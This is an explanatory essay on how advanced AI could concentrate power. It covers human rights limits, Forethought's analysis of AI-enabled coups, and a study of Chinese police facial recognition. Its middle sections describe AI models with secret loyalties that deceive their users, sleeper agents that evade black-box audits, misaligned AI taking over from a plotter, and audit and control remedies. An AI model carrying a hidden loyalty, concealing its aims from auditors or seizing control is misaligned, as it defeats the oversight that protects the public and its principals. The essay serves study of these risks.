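# Concentration of power through advanced AI and the case for international limits based on human rights

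## What concentration of power means, and how human rights law limits power

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may let a few people, companies or governments do work that has always needed the cooperation of many others. Armies need soldiers, ministries need clerks and large firms need staff, and these people can refuse an order, leak a document or quit. Some researchers and officials fear that AI systems able to replace them would remove one of the oldest limits on power and let a few people control everyone else. Others doubt that the technology will go so far, or expect elections, courts and competition to keep power in check. Some lawyers and diplomats who take the danger seriously look for an answer in international human rights law, which consists of treaties and customary rules, most of them binding on states, that protect individuals' basic interests. They have proposed new treaties,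 lists of forbidden uses and new rights. Whether these proposals could work depends on what the danger is and what existing law can already do about it.

### Three forms of concentration

Power becomes concentrated when a few people or bodies gain control over others that the others can no longer check, contest or reverse. The loss of checks is the most important part of this definition, because every government and employer controls people, but voters, judges, unions and rival employers keep that control within bounds. *Extreme power concentration*, a 2025 article by Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, uses a much stricter definition, under which a small number of people make all the important decisions about the future. Nobody is near that today. By her figures, almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections,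 yet no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income and no company earns as much as 1 per cent of it. (For companies she compares revenue with GDP, which if anything overstates their size, since GDP counts only the value that each firm adds.) Her definition suits the worst case, but people can gain a good deal of unchecked power long before then, when law has a better chance of stopping them.

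The most dramatic way to concentrate power is to seize the state. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group takes power illegitimately, using AI to do what once required many people's cooperation. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* identifies leaders of frontier AI projects (those building the most capable current models), heads of state and military officials as the people most likely to attempt one.

Leaders already in office can tighten their control without a coup. Surveillance helps them find opponents early, and automated administration makes them less dependent on officials who might refuse to cooperate. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, traces the concentration of state power to these two tools and notes that democratic governments have also greatly increased their spending on AI surveillance. Hadshar, in a footnote to her 80,000 Hours article, calls the line between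 democratic backsliding and a coup by a sitting leader "blurry and political". The difference still matters in law, because a president who dismantles the courts by statute has a claim to legality that a rebellious colonel lacks.

Companies can gain control without a change of government. In one scenario from an 80,000 Hours interview with Hadshar, elections continue and voters grow richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide foreign policy, direct investment and shape what people read and believe. In 2017, the economist Luigi Zingales described the underlying loop, in which market power gives a firm the means and motive to acquire political power, which it can then use to protect its market. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain, applies his argument to the industry's inputs.

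These forms can reinforce one another. A group that takes over a leading company gains wealth and control over information, which it can use to try to take over the state. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) lists military power grabs and economic concentration as mechanisms within a single process. But the forms need different safeguards. Breaking up a dominant cloud provider, for example, would not restrain a secret police or settle who commands military AI.

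### How it differs from inequality and market share

Discussions of AI often treat concentration of power as part of inequality. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, has a single category for "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". An expert who rates that category as urgent may be thinking of dictatorship or poverty, and readers cannot determine which from the rating.

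Inequality and concentration of power can each occur without the other. If AI enriched millions of shareholders across many countries and left wages flat, inequality would rise, but none of those shareholders would necessarily have power over anyone. Hadshar acknowledges in the 80,000 Hours article that people under extremely concentrated power might live in far greater material comfort than the very richest do now, if the powerful allowed it. Those people would have no say in whether the comfort lasted.

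Market share is also a poor proxy for the risk to people's rights. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, accepts that large firms can provide reliable services and spread useful tools, and holds that concentration does not by itself violate anyone's rights. He argues that the risk is greatest when people need a service to take part in economic or social life, they cannot easily replace the provider, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can obtain effective review. His practical test is therefore whether the people affected can understand a decision, negotiate its conditions, change provider or get someone to review it.

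Suppose one bakery chain sells 60 per cent of a city's bread. A dissatisfied customer can go to another shop, and one who falls ill can sue. Now suppose a welfare office uses one company's model to decide claims. A claimant who loses her benefit cannot find out why, her caseworker cannot explain the decision, and the office would need years to switch because it has built its records around the company's software. The company has more power over her than the bakery has over any customer, even if its share of the market for such software is small and the model judged her claim correctly.

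Counting the products on sale can mislead for the same reason. Marciniak notes that several competing models may depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. His test also applies to governments, where changing provider means voting the rulers out. He offers no measurements and chose his examples to illustrate mechanisms, so when dependence becomes control remains a matter of judgement.

The test also guards against treating all influence as concentration of power. The editors of a symposium in the online journal Just Security use "AI power" for the potential of AI to shape people's prospects, options and attitudes, which would include even a film recommendation. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe, so anyone who predicts one must explain how influence turns harmful and why the available means of correction fail.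 It adds that spreading powerful AI widely is not automatically safe either, because governments may then be unable to monitor it.

### Human rights law and the states it binds

Modern human rights law started with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly proclaimed in 1948 as a common standard for all peoples. The Declaration was soft law, which sets standards without binding anyone, while hard law binds those who accept it. According to the Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022), the Declaration's provisions have since become binding as customary law, the rules that states follow consistently because they regard them as obligatory. Lawyers disagree about how many of its articles have become customary law.

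Two treaties, the Covenants, made the Declaration's ideals legally binding. The United Nations' *The International Bill of Human Rights* (1978) contains four texts: the Declaration, the two Covenants and an Optional Protocol, an additional treaty attached to the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The General Assembly adopted both Covenants on 16 December 1966, with no state opposing or abstaining. In the UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), states promise to realise rights such as work, health and education progressively, as far as their resources allow. The UN General Assembly's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) makes no such allowance for resources. Its Article 2(1) requires each state to "respect and ensure" the rights of everyone within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction.

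A treaty becomes binding in steps, and a proposal's prospects often depend on which step it has reached. Negotiators first adopt a text, which fixes its wording. States then sign. Where the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet bind a state to the whole treaty, but it immediately obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, according to the IAEA's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. A state that has signed then formally accepts the treaty as binding by ratifying it. A state that did not sign in time can usually accede instead, with the same legal effect.

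Even then, the treaty may not bind its parties until it enters into force. Article 27 of the economic Covenant set that date at three months after the thirty-fifth state had ratified or acceded. The civil and political Covenant entered into force on 23 March 1976, almost ten years after its adoption. Wikipedia's article *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, in a copy from March 2026, lists 175 parties but only 74 signatories, because most of the later parties acceded. A state that does not join a treaty has no obligations under it.

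Every right needs a duty-bearer, the state or other body that must act or refrain from acting to uphold it. Under the Covenants the duty-bearer is the state, and this works differently for each form of concentration. When rulers tighten their control, the state breaks its own duties, which is the kind of abuse the law's drafters knew best. When plotters seize the state, they take over the duty-bearer, so the Covenants still bind the country but the judges and ministers who would apply them now answer to the plotters. When a company holds the power, the duty still falls on the state, although the state is not in control.

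### The rights that bear on power, and when a state may limit them

Several rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect people's ability to contest power. Privacy lets opponents confer, and the freedoms of expression, assembly and association let them persuade and organise. Elections let them replace a government, and the right to an effective remedy lets them have an abuse undone. Self-determination, in Article 1 of both this Covenant and the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, belongs to whole peoples, who may "freely determine their political status".

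| Right | Article | Limits that the Covenant allows |
|---|---|---|
| Self-determination | 1 | No limitation clause |
| Effective remedy | 2(3) | No limitation clause |
| Privacy, home and correspondence | 17 | No arbitrary or unlawful interference |
| Expression, including access to information | 19 | Restrictions set by law and necessary for others' rights or reputations, national security, public order, health or morals |
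| Peaceful assembly | 21 | Restrictions that conform to law and are necessary in a democratic society for a listed aim |
| Association, including trade unions | 22 | Much the same as for assembly |
| Taking part in public affairs, voting, standing for election | 25 | No unreasonable restrictions |

Lawyers derive a three-part test from clauses like those in Articles 19, 21 and 22. A state that restricts a right must show that a law provides for the restriction (legality), that its purpose is on the clause's list of permitted aims (legitimate aim), and that it is necessary and proportionate. The clauses do not mention proportionality, but courts and UN experts read it into the word "necessary". They apply much the same reasoning to privacy, although Article 17 refers only to "arbitrary or unlawful" interference.

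A government that wants an AI system to read all private messages for signs of planned riots needs a law that citizens can consult, so a secret order is not enough. The surveillance must also serve a legitimate aim, such as protecting public order by preventing violence, rather than keeping the ruling party in office. The government must then show that less intrusive measures, such as a judge's warrant against named suspects, would not be enough. Finally, the gain in safety must justify reading the messages of millions of people who have planned nothing.

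The test works well against a particular measure but less well against the accumulation of power, because a court examines one restriction at a time, and a government can gain a great deal of control through measures that each look reasonable. An emergency weakens the test further, and the person who proclaims the emergency may well be the person best placed to take over the state from within. Under Article 4, when an officially proclaimed emergency "threatens the life of the nation", a state may suspend many of its obligations as far as the situation strictly requires, and must notify the other parties of what it has suspended and why. The article exempts some rights from suspension, including life, freedom from torture and freedom of thought, but none of the rights in the table.

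### Why companies are a hard case

A company does not have to pass the three-part test when it closes a user's account, because it is not a party to the Covenant. Shany (2025), who argues for new AI-specific standards in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill*, explains that states built human rights law mainly to regulate themselves, so applying it to private firms remains a major challenge. The European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights has a similar gap. It binds the Union's institutions, and its member states when they implement Union law, but Marciniak stresses that it does not turn every private business decision into a claim under the Charter. Article 5(1) of the civil and political Covenant does mention private actors. Under it, no "State, group or person" may interpret the Covenant as giving them a right to destroy the rights of others. This prevents a company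 from using the Covenant to justify such conduct, but it places no duty on the company.

The main international attempt to close the gap is the work of John Ruggie, the UN Secretary-General's special representative on business and human rights from 2005 to 2011. Ruggie (2011), in *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, set out three pillars: the state's duty to protect people from abuse by third parties, the company's responsibility to respect rights, and victims' access to remedy. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles on 16 June 2011. In a recollection that Backer (2024) quotes, Ruggie explained that he proposed the word "endorse" although no UN resolution had ever used it for a text that governments had not negotiated. The word gave the principles authority but did not make them a treaty, and the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*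 (2011) expressly states that they create no new obligations in international law.

The duty to protect has the strongest legal basis, because it restates obligations states already have. A state must take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies. This is a standard of conduct, so a state is not responsible for every private abuse, only for failing to take these steps or for abuse attributable to it. If a state controls a company, the company's abuse may count as the state's own violation, and a government that contracts out public services keeps its human rights obligations. Both points matter for governments that use a private developer's AI models to run their offices.

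According to the commentary on Principle 2, international human rights law generally neither requires states to regulate what their companies do abroad nor forbids them from doing so. An AI developer's home government therefore has the most leverage over the firm but no general duty to use it on behalf of foreign users, while those users' own governments have a duty to protect them but often little leverage.

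All companies have a responsibility to respect human rights wherever they operate, over and above national law. This requires due diligence, which means finding out in advance whom the business might harm, preventing that harm and addressing any that still occurs. The drafters used different verbs to mark the difference in legal force between the roles of states and companies. States "must" protect rights under Principle 1, while businesses "should" respect them under Principle 11, as reproduced in Shift's *Pillar 2*. Firms have used this latitude, and Shany finds that some of the major AI companies have only very general human rights policies, which do not specify which rights apply to their products or how, and that these companies tend not to provide independent complaints mechanisms.

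The principles depend most on somebody coming forward when it comes to remedy. Human rights bodies mostly work through individual victims, and Shany judges that method largely ineffective for AI because so much of the harm is dispersed and hard to see. If a lender's model ranks a woman too low, she may never learn that a model ranked her. A company's growing power over a ministry or a market is even harder to bring before a court, because for years it may injure nobody who could be named in a complaint.

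## The argument that AI could let a small group seize power

Human rights remedies all depend on people to carry them out. A judge has to hear the case, officials have to obey the ruling, and soldiers have to refuse to act against the court when a leader loses. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published by Forethought in April 2025, argues that advanced AI could let a leader do without most of these people. One person or a small group could then seize a country, even an established democracy, and hold it without anyone else's support.

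### The people a coup has needed

The argument starts from the observation that, historically, even dictators have depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to cooperate. Forethought cites more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Mature democracies have rarely had even an attempted coup, because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be too.

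The success of a coup depends as much on what soldiers expect each other to do as on their loyalty. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which treats a military coup as a problem of coordination. Soldiers do not want to kill their compatriots or end up on the losing side, so each tries to guess whom the rest will follow. If the plotters can make their victory look settled, even soldiers who preferred the old government go along, since each believes he would be resisting alone. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could be enough to carry out a coup.

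Plotters have therefore needed a small number of people to act and a much larger number to stand aside. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives the example of Chile, where President Salvador Allende's coalition raised its vote from 36 per cent in 1970 to 44 per cent in the congressional elections of March 1973. Six months later the armed forces overthrew him despite his growing support. Civilians have more influence afterwards, when the new rulers have to govern. Davidson mentions a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic one after discontent had spread through society.

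Forethought expects AI to weaken two checks on seizing power, the need for people to carry out the takeover and the need for the wider population to cooperate. Automated forces could replace the people who carry it out, and automated workers could make strikes and civil disobedience useless. A new ruler could also replace the allies who had helped him. He would have less reason to keep citizens content if his revenue came from AI companies instead of taxpayers.

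### How capable the AI would have to be

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar considered the AI of April 2025 too limited to help much with a coup. They focus on later systems that outperform the best human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can run robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. They find this plausible within five or ten years, as do several heads of AI companies. They also acknowledge a 2023 survey in which researchers' median dates for such AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition used. Someone who believes the later dates can accept the argument and still see little urgency.

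Forethought also estimates how large an AI workforce one company could run. The research group Epoch projects that by 2030 the largest AI company will have computing capacity of about 10²³ operations per second, the output of roughly 100 million H100s, an AI chip made by Nvidia, running 40 per cent of the time. Estimates of the human brain's computation range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. If an AI system got as much out of each operation as a brain does, the company could run between

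10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁶ and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10¹⁰

copies, or one million to ten billion, all of them working day and night. The enormous range comes from uncertainty about the brain, and Forethought's researchers lean towards the upper end. But the calculation takes for granted that AI will match people operation for operation, which is the point that sceptics dispute. It shows what would follow from human-level AI and has no bearing on when, or whether, anyone will build it.

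### Replacing supporters, deceiving them or outclassing them

Forethought names three developments that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce that obeys only the head of an institution. This could happen in the open, because leaders have legitimate authority and can ask for obedient systems. Military AI already follows instructions and leaves its human operators responsible for whether those instructions are legal. If armies kept that arrangement when machines replaced soldiers, they would lose the people who might have refused an illegal order. The alternative is to build machines that judge whether an order is lawful, but generals may not trust them to do so, especially in a war.

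In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggests that current American law might permit a robot army that simply obeyed the president as commander-in-chief. He thinks this would violate the intent of the Constitution, but he is not confident that the text rules it out. No court has decided the question, so this is one researcher's reading. Obedient AI would also matter in civilian offices, because governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use. Cheap AI labour would let them watch more people and pursue opponents selectively.

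An AI system can also have a secret loyalty, appearing to serve the army or ministry that uses it while working for someone else, as a human spy would. Forethought thinks executives at a leading AI company are the most likely to benefit, ahead of officials and foreign governments. In April 2025, its researchers thought hiding such a loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult, because the work took many people and testers could easily find the deception. They expect both obstacles to shrink. If AI systems did the research, an executive could alter a model without involving any employees. Each generation of models could then pass the loyalty to the next, long before any army considered buying one.

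Experiments support part of this argument. AI developers have trained "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular condition triggers hidden behaviour. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers gave test models narrow secret loyalties that auditors failed to detect when they could examine only the models' behaviour. These models were far less capable than the ones Forethought fears, and no country's armed forces depended on them.

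Banerjee (2026), in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, is more hopeful and argues that defenders have structural advantages. He distinguishes how many situations trigger an AI's secret loyalty from how many kinds of action it produces. The distinction suggests a difficulty for plotters, because a loyalty that appears only in rare circumstances and does one small thing is hard to find but would not be enough to seize a country, while one broad enough to redirect an army in an unforeseen crisis gives testers more to find. Nobody has tested this at the scale of an army.

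The remaining danger is exclusive access, when a few people have capabilities that nobody else can match. Forethought expects the number of leading projects to fall as costs rise, and cites an estimate that the largest training run would cost over a billion dollars by early 2027. Governments might also merge projects for security. Inside each project, automation could reduce the number of people who work with the best models, and an executive or head of state could demand unmonitored access. These few people could hide what their systems can do, since in April 2025 no rule required companies to disclose the abilities of models they used only internally.

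Even a short lead in AI could matter. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the present pace, a company's six-month lead over its rivals would equal five years of progress at today's rate. The paper predicts slower gains wherever research needs long or expensive experiments. New weapons need field trials and factories, so a lead in AI might take time to become a military lead.

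### Who could attempt it

A head of state has the most direct route to seizing power, through automated forces that answer to him. Forethought also describes a leader who seizes power without such forces. He uses superior AI for political strategy, propaganda and legal analysis, wins large majorities, and removes checks on his power one by one until he can dissolve the legislature. Military officers might take command of automated units. They might also control an AI adviser that the rest of the army relied on, and use it to spread the belief that a coup had already succeeded, which Singh considers the belief that matters most.

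To seize power by force, the head of an AI company would need to get the army's systems built with a hidden loyalty, break into those systems, or build a private force with automated factories. The last is the only military route that does not require the state to have already automated part of its own forces.

Davidson sees larger technical obstacles for companies than for presidents. A president can act openly and claim a legal right at every step, while a company has to keep its secret for years. In the AXRP interview, he points out that a better test could expose the secret long after the company had trained the model. Because a general-purpose model would not fly the drones itself, it would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems and keep a way into all of them, while contractors and security staff who already worry about foreign spies checked the designs. Davidson says this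 might be impossible.

One of Forethought's scenarios combines all three developments. Without its invented names, it amounts to this argument:

1. A government puts all leading AI development under one authority and gives its director wide powers.
2. The project automates its own research, and the director no longer needs human researchers who might object.
3. The director has the AI systems build a hidden loyalty to him into their successors.
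4. Nobody outside the project has AI good enough to find it.
5. The armed forces adopt the project's systems on a large scale.
6. In a crisis, the director can therefore command the armed forces, and the generals cannot countermand him.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, but the evidence for them is uneven. American politicians and a congressional commission have called for a centralised project, which gives the first some support. Researchers have built crude versions of the hidden loyalty in the third. The fourth and fifth are conjecture. If each of the five had an even chance and they were independent, all five would come true about 3 per cent of the time. But they are not independent, because a single project with no competitors would make a hidden loyalty much harder for outsiders to find and would leave the army with nobody else to buy from, so the true figure could be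 much higher. This is also only one scenario among several.

### The remedies, and whose consent they need

Forethought recommends rules against using AI for coups, technical measures that enforce those rules, and arrangements that let several parties object. Such remedies often have to be adopted by the same people they would restrain.

| Remedy | Whom it restrains | Who has to agree |
|---|---|---|
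| Rules on how a model behaves, which the company trains it to follow | Users, staff and executives | The company's executives |
| Terms of service in government contracts | The government | Company and government, when they sign |
| Audits for secret loyalties | The company's executives | The company, unless the law compels it |
| Sharing capabilities among several parties | Whoever would otherwise hold them alone | The holder, unless a law or contract compels it |
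| Several independent suppliers of military AI | AI companies | The government |
| Divided command over military AI | The head of state and senior officers | The head of state or the legislature |

Forethought wants independent auditors to examine a model's inner workings, its training data and preferably the code that produced it, because the model's outward behaviour may reveal nothing. Companies should also divide the work of training among separate teams, and record a digital fingerprint of each finished model so that later tampering can be detected. In the AXRP interview, Davidson adds that companies could deposit copies of their models in a secure place. Someone plotting a coup could not then destroy the evidence, and would have to worry that tests not yet invented might expose it. An executive planning a coup would be unlikely to adopt these measures voluntarily, so a legislature would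 have to require them.

Sharing carries a second danger because a capability that could help a plotter may also help a terrorist. Forethought therefore recommends that companies make political and strategic skills public where they can, and give hacking skills to the defenders of critical systems first. It recommends that several government bodies oversee weapons research without wider release, and that nobody have sole access to any of these capabilities. The supplier rule needs similar care, because having two drone manufacturers offers little protection if both use the same AI company's models to design their drones.

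Contracts are harder to undo because neither side can change them alone. A government cannot rewrite a company's terms of service, and a company cannot make the army buy only from it. This protection depends on the government and the company having different interests and enough strength to defend them. In the AXRP interview, Davidson says companies might be in a weak position if the executive branch demanded models without safeguards. A single national project could also remove the difference in interests. Forethought advises against such a project unless other risks require it, but for different reasons. It argues that outsiders could hardly check the project's systems for secret loyalties, that the project would have less incentive to share its capabilities, and that one flaw could reach every system the government and army used.

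The researchers concede that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. But they argue that many people who would take power if it came easily would not fight for it, so it is worth preventing the opportunity. They also argue that no one yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, which gives even powerful people a reason to want protection from the others. This second argument is weaker, because the presidents of two countries and the heads of a few companies know that only they have a chance of seizing it, and the likely winner becomes clearer as one of them pulls ahead.

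The rule that AI systems should obey the law also has problems. In the AXRP interview, Filan objects that states can become too stable, noting that the United States exists because some British colonies broke the law. Davidson accepts that even a careful version of the rule might fix too much in place. He says that once a country has automated its army, the army's designers will have decided in advance, intentionally or not, which side it takes in a constitutional crisis. Forethought considers training the machines to defer to a court, but points out that the court could then stage the coup. A ruler who controls the legislature can also make a measure lawful at home even though it breaches the human rights Covenants, so designers would need to specify which law a machine should follow when the two conflict.

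Forethought designed its remedies for democracies. Davidson sees a very large risk that one-man rule will tighten further in China and Russia, because their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power, and he admits in the AXRP interview that this can feel hopeless. He thinks refusing to sell them AI would only delay the problem until China could supply itself and other autocracies. Foreigners also have a stake in what happens in the leading country. Davidson thinks an America with many centres of power would share more of AI's benefits, if only because its companies would compete for customers abroad, while a dictator could force them all to charge extortionate prices.

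### Whether a plotter needs a long lead

Forethought argues that the danger would remain even with several equally capable companies, although one dominant project would make it much greater. The claim about several companies is less convincing for an executive plotting in secret than for some other plotters. He would need AI that can hide things from everyone else's AI, and an army that buys mostly from him, and both require him to be far ahead of his competitors.

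A president could seize power without having better AI than his opponents. In the AXRP interview, Filan asks why other people would not use powerful AI of their own to stop a coup. Davidson answers that opponents might have an AI system as clever as the president's, but they could not install it on the army's robots, and its advice would carry no legal authority inside a ministry. The president would not need brilliant strategic advice, because having every military robot obey him would be an obvious advantage. Sharing AI capabilities widely would therefore do much more to restrain a company than a head of state, who would be restrained only by rules about command and control.

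### Rivals, courts and the plotter's own doubts

Davidson thinks that a second strong company would provide much of the protection that many companies would. In the AXRP interview he suggests that two companies could audit each other's models for hidden loyalties, and that one company's system could operate a military robot while the other's could shut it down. A plotter would then have to corrupt both. Filan adds that employees who change jobs carry knowledge between companies, which keeps any one from pulling far ahead, and Davidson agrees that staff would talk if their employer planned something notable. This safeguard exists today, but it lasts only as long as the companies employ people close enough to the work to notice such plans.

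Courts have a longer record, and it is mixed. Davidson's best example of a takeover from within is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades that most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. Its leaders packed the courts and the legislature without AI. This shows that a patient executive can defeat the courts, but not that AI would make such defeats more common. Forethought predicts that it would, reasoning that a leader who can replace reluctant officials with AI has fewer people to persuade.

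Filan also wonders whether fear would stop a plotter. An executive who had made a model secretly loyal would know that models can conceal their aims, so he might wonder whether his own was deceiving him, and he already has a pleasant life to lose. Davidson replies that the company could keep some of its tests out of the model's training, so that a model that had learned to fool outsiders would still fail them. He also expects people to be able to build a secret loyalty well before a model could develop one unaided, because a large research effort could teach the model to pass every known test. But he grants in the AXRP interview that a plotter would have to push his systems into the armed forces faster than his rivals did, and that worries about the systems' reliability might hold him back.

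### Coups and takeover by AI itself

Many AI safety researchers worry that AI systems with aims of their own could seize power from everybody. In a coup carried out with AI, the systems instead do what a person wants, so research that makes AI obedient does not prevent one and could help a plotter who trusted the result. Forethought argues that coups are possible whether or not this research succeeds. If it fails and nobody notices, a leader may give control of an army to systems that only seem loyal, win his coup, and later lose the country to them.

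Most of the remedies work against both coups and misaligned AI. Audits, secure training and disclosure of what models can do would expose a hidden aim no matter who put it there. Davidson sees one major conflict between guarding against the two dangers, over whether a country should have a single AI project. Centralising could reduce reckless competition and make theft harder, which helps against misaligned AI, but it makes a coup easier. He says in the AXRP interview that a well-designed central project might still be better than the current situation, where little restrains companies, but he would prefer several regulated projects.

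The argument that a human coup is the lesser evil, and even a kind of protection against an AI takeover, depends on the weak assumption that a coup would make things safer. Suppose that rule by a human dictator would destroy a tenth of the future's value, that rule by AI would destroy all of it, and that a coup would end the race to build ever stronger systems. A coup would then be worth having whenever the chance of an AI takeover without one exceeded 10 per cent. But someone who seizes power against the wishes of most people cannot rely on them to supervise his AI systems, so he has to trust those systems with his weapons. If they have hidden aims, he has already given them much of what they need to take over. A coup in one country would also leave the race with other countries running, unless that country was already far ahead.

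Davidson ranks coups second in importance among the dangers of AI, behind takeover by AI itself, but thinks extra effort on coups is worth more because few people work on them. He ranks coups above terrorism with AI-designed pathogens because few people want to kill everyone and powerful people share an interest in stopping those who do, whereas many people want more power and some of them will control AI.

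Tom Davidson told the podcast AXRP that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States is 10 per cent, a figure he called "very made up" and which is roughly the same as his estimate for takeover by AI. He reached it by assuming two uncertain steps, each about 40 per cent likely, which together give 16 per cent. He added that the estimate should perhaps be higher because a president and a company could each attempt a coup. The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* applies the 10 per cent to a 30-year period. The figure reflects one well-informed researcher's level of concern and could not be derived from data on past coups, because none of them involved AI of this kind.

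### The discussion after Claude Mythos Preview

In late 2025 one could still argue that AI had not given small groups this sort of power. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), a paper on American defence, concluded that AI did not so far seem to let small groups seriously threaten the survival of the United States, though it was making potent threats easier to create. In spring 2026 the AI company Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

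A post on the online forum LessWrong, *how should we update on ai enabled coups post mythos*, predicts that once other developers have models similar to Mythos, a smaller group with less expertise will be able to attack important digital infrastructure, and some routes to a coup will become more plausible. A few people might cause targeted disruption at the right moment without overwhelming force.

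Mythos is good evidence that AI can do expert hacking, one of the abilities on Forethought's list. The rest of the argument is still hypothetical. Disrupting a country is much easier than ruling it, and a group that shut down the power grid would still have to convince the army that it had taken power. Seizing power by hacking military robots would work only if the army already depended on them. The LessWrong post warns that dangerous skills will spread, while Forethought's worst cases involve a few people keeping them to themselves. If the skills spread, more groups could try to seize power, but defenders would have them too, and people inside an AI company would lose the overwhelming advantage they would need for a coup.

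For a time, though, Anthropic had nearly exclusive access to Mythos and chose whom to share it with. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected partners, including Apple, Amazon's cloud business, Google and the bank JP Morgan Chase, privileged use of the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. This closely resembles Forethought's advice to strengthen critical systems before releasing hacking tools more widely. But Forethought also wanted auditors, legislators from all the main parties and other independent bodies to have a say over such capabilities. With Glasswing, one company decided which institutions were important enough to defend themselves first, without agreed public rules.

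## Facial recognition and protest in China

A president who rules through robot soldiers is still hypothetical, but governments have used weaker AI to watch their citizens for years. Since at least 2013, Chinese police have been buying facial recognition software, which matches a face on camera to a known person. In *AI-tocracy*, a study in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) used records of these purchases to test whether the technology strengthens the government that buys it. They inferred a loop in which unrest leads local police to buy facial recognition, the systems dampen later unrest, and the contracts help the suppliers develop more software.

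### Unrest, contracts and software

To measure unrest, the economists took 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database that extracts events from news reports around the world. They searched almost three million Chinese government contracts and found 28,023 between security agencies, mostly police, and facial-recognition companies. One municipal police department in Heilongjiang, a province of fewer than 40 million people, ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people. To measure innovation, they counted the new programs and major upgrades that the companies had registered with the industry ministry.

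Censorship could distort a protest count based on news reports. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally left reports of local unrest alone, and that counts from the American broadcaster Radio Free Asia are very similar.

### Using the weather to find causes

Beraja and colleagues compared each prefecture, the level of government below the province, with itself over time. Comparing restive places with quiet ones would mislead, because another factor, such as fast economic growth, might cause both protests and police spending. Police purchases rose only slightly before unrest, jumped in the following quarter and then fell back, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest.

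They also used the weather to test whether protests lead police to buy more facial recognition. Suppose people in several cities are ready to protest on the same day, but a thunderstorm keeps those in one city indoors. The storm has nothing to do with police budgets, so if the dry cities then buy more facial recognition than the stormy one, the protests are probably the reason. A statistical procedure chose the most useful predictors of protest from 18 weather measures, combined with one another and with whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. Weather without unrest elsewhere did not predict purchases, which makes it less likely that storms affected police spending other than through protests.

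It is harder to establish whether the systems reduce unrest. Places with more unrest buy more AI, so simply comparing places could make it look as if the technology caused protests. The economists instead looked at weather that usually brings people out to protest, and asked whether it has a smaller effect where the police already own more AI.

The table gives the simplest version of each main estimate. A standard deviation measures how much a quantity typically varies. The ranges are approximate 95 per cent intervals based on the published standard errors.

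| What the economists estimated | Estimate | Approximate range |
|---|---|---|
| Police AI purchases after unrest rises by one standard deviation | +0.20 standard deviations | 0.11 to 0.28 |
| The same, using only unrest that the weather predicts | +0.38 standard deviations | 0.21 to 0.54 |
| Change in the weather's effect on unrest (normally +0.92) where police own one standard deviation more AI | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
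| The same, for AI and surveillance cameras together | −0.57 | −1.02 to −0.12 |
| Extra programs a supplier registers within two years of a first police contract after high unrest | +10.7 | 3.5 to 17.9 |
| Extra chance that such a supplier starts exporting, compared with suppliers to other agencies | +3.2 percentage points | −0.3 to 6.7 |

The evidence that unrest leads to purchases is strong, but the weather-based figure of 0.38 is probably too high. It depends on how a computer randomly divides the data. When the economists repeated the calculation with 100 different random starting points, the median was 0.24, close to the simpler estimate.

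Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. Departments that acquired AI hired fewer officers a year later, and a larger share of the new recruits worked at desks. This is a small example of machines replacing people whose cooperation a ruler once needed, although police still need officers to analyse what the systems find.

### Did the systems reduce unrest?

The evidence that police AI reduces unrest is weaker. Where the police own an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation shift towards protest-friendly weather raises unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they own one standard deviation more, the same shift raises it by 0.69, about a quarter less. In two of the four versions of this test, the result narrowly misses the usual 5 per cent threshold for statistical significance.

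The estimate also describes how strongly unrest responds to the weather, not the overall amount of unrest. In a quarter of average weather, the same extra AI goes with only 0.008 of a standard deviation less unrest, and in two versions that difference is indistinguishable from zero. The police seem to have reduced unrest in the worst quarters, but not by much in ordinary ones.

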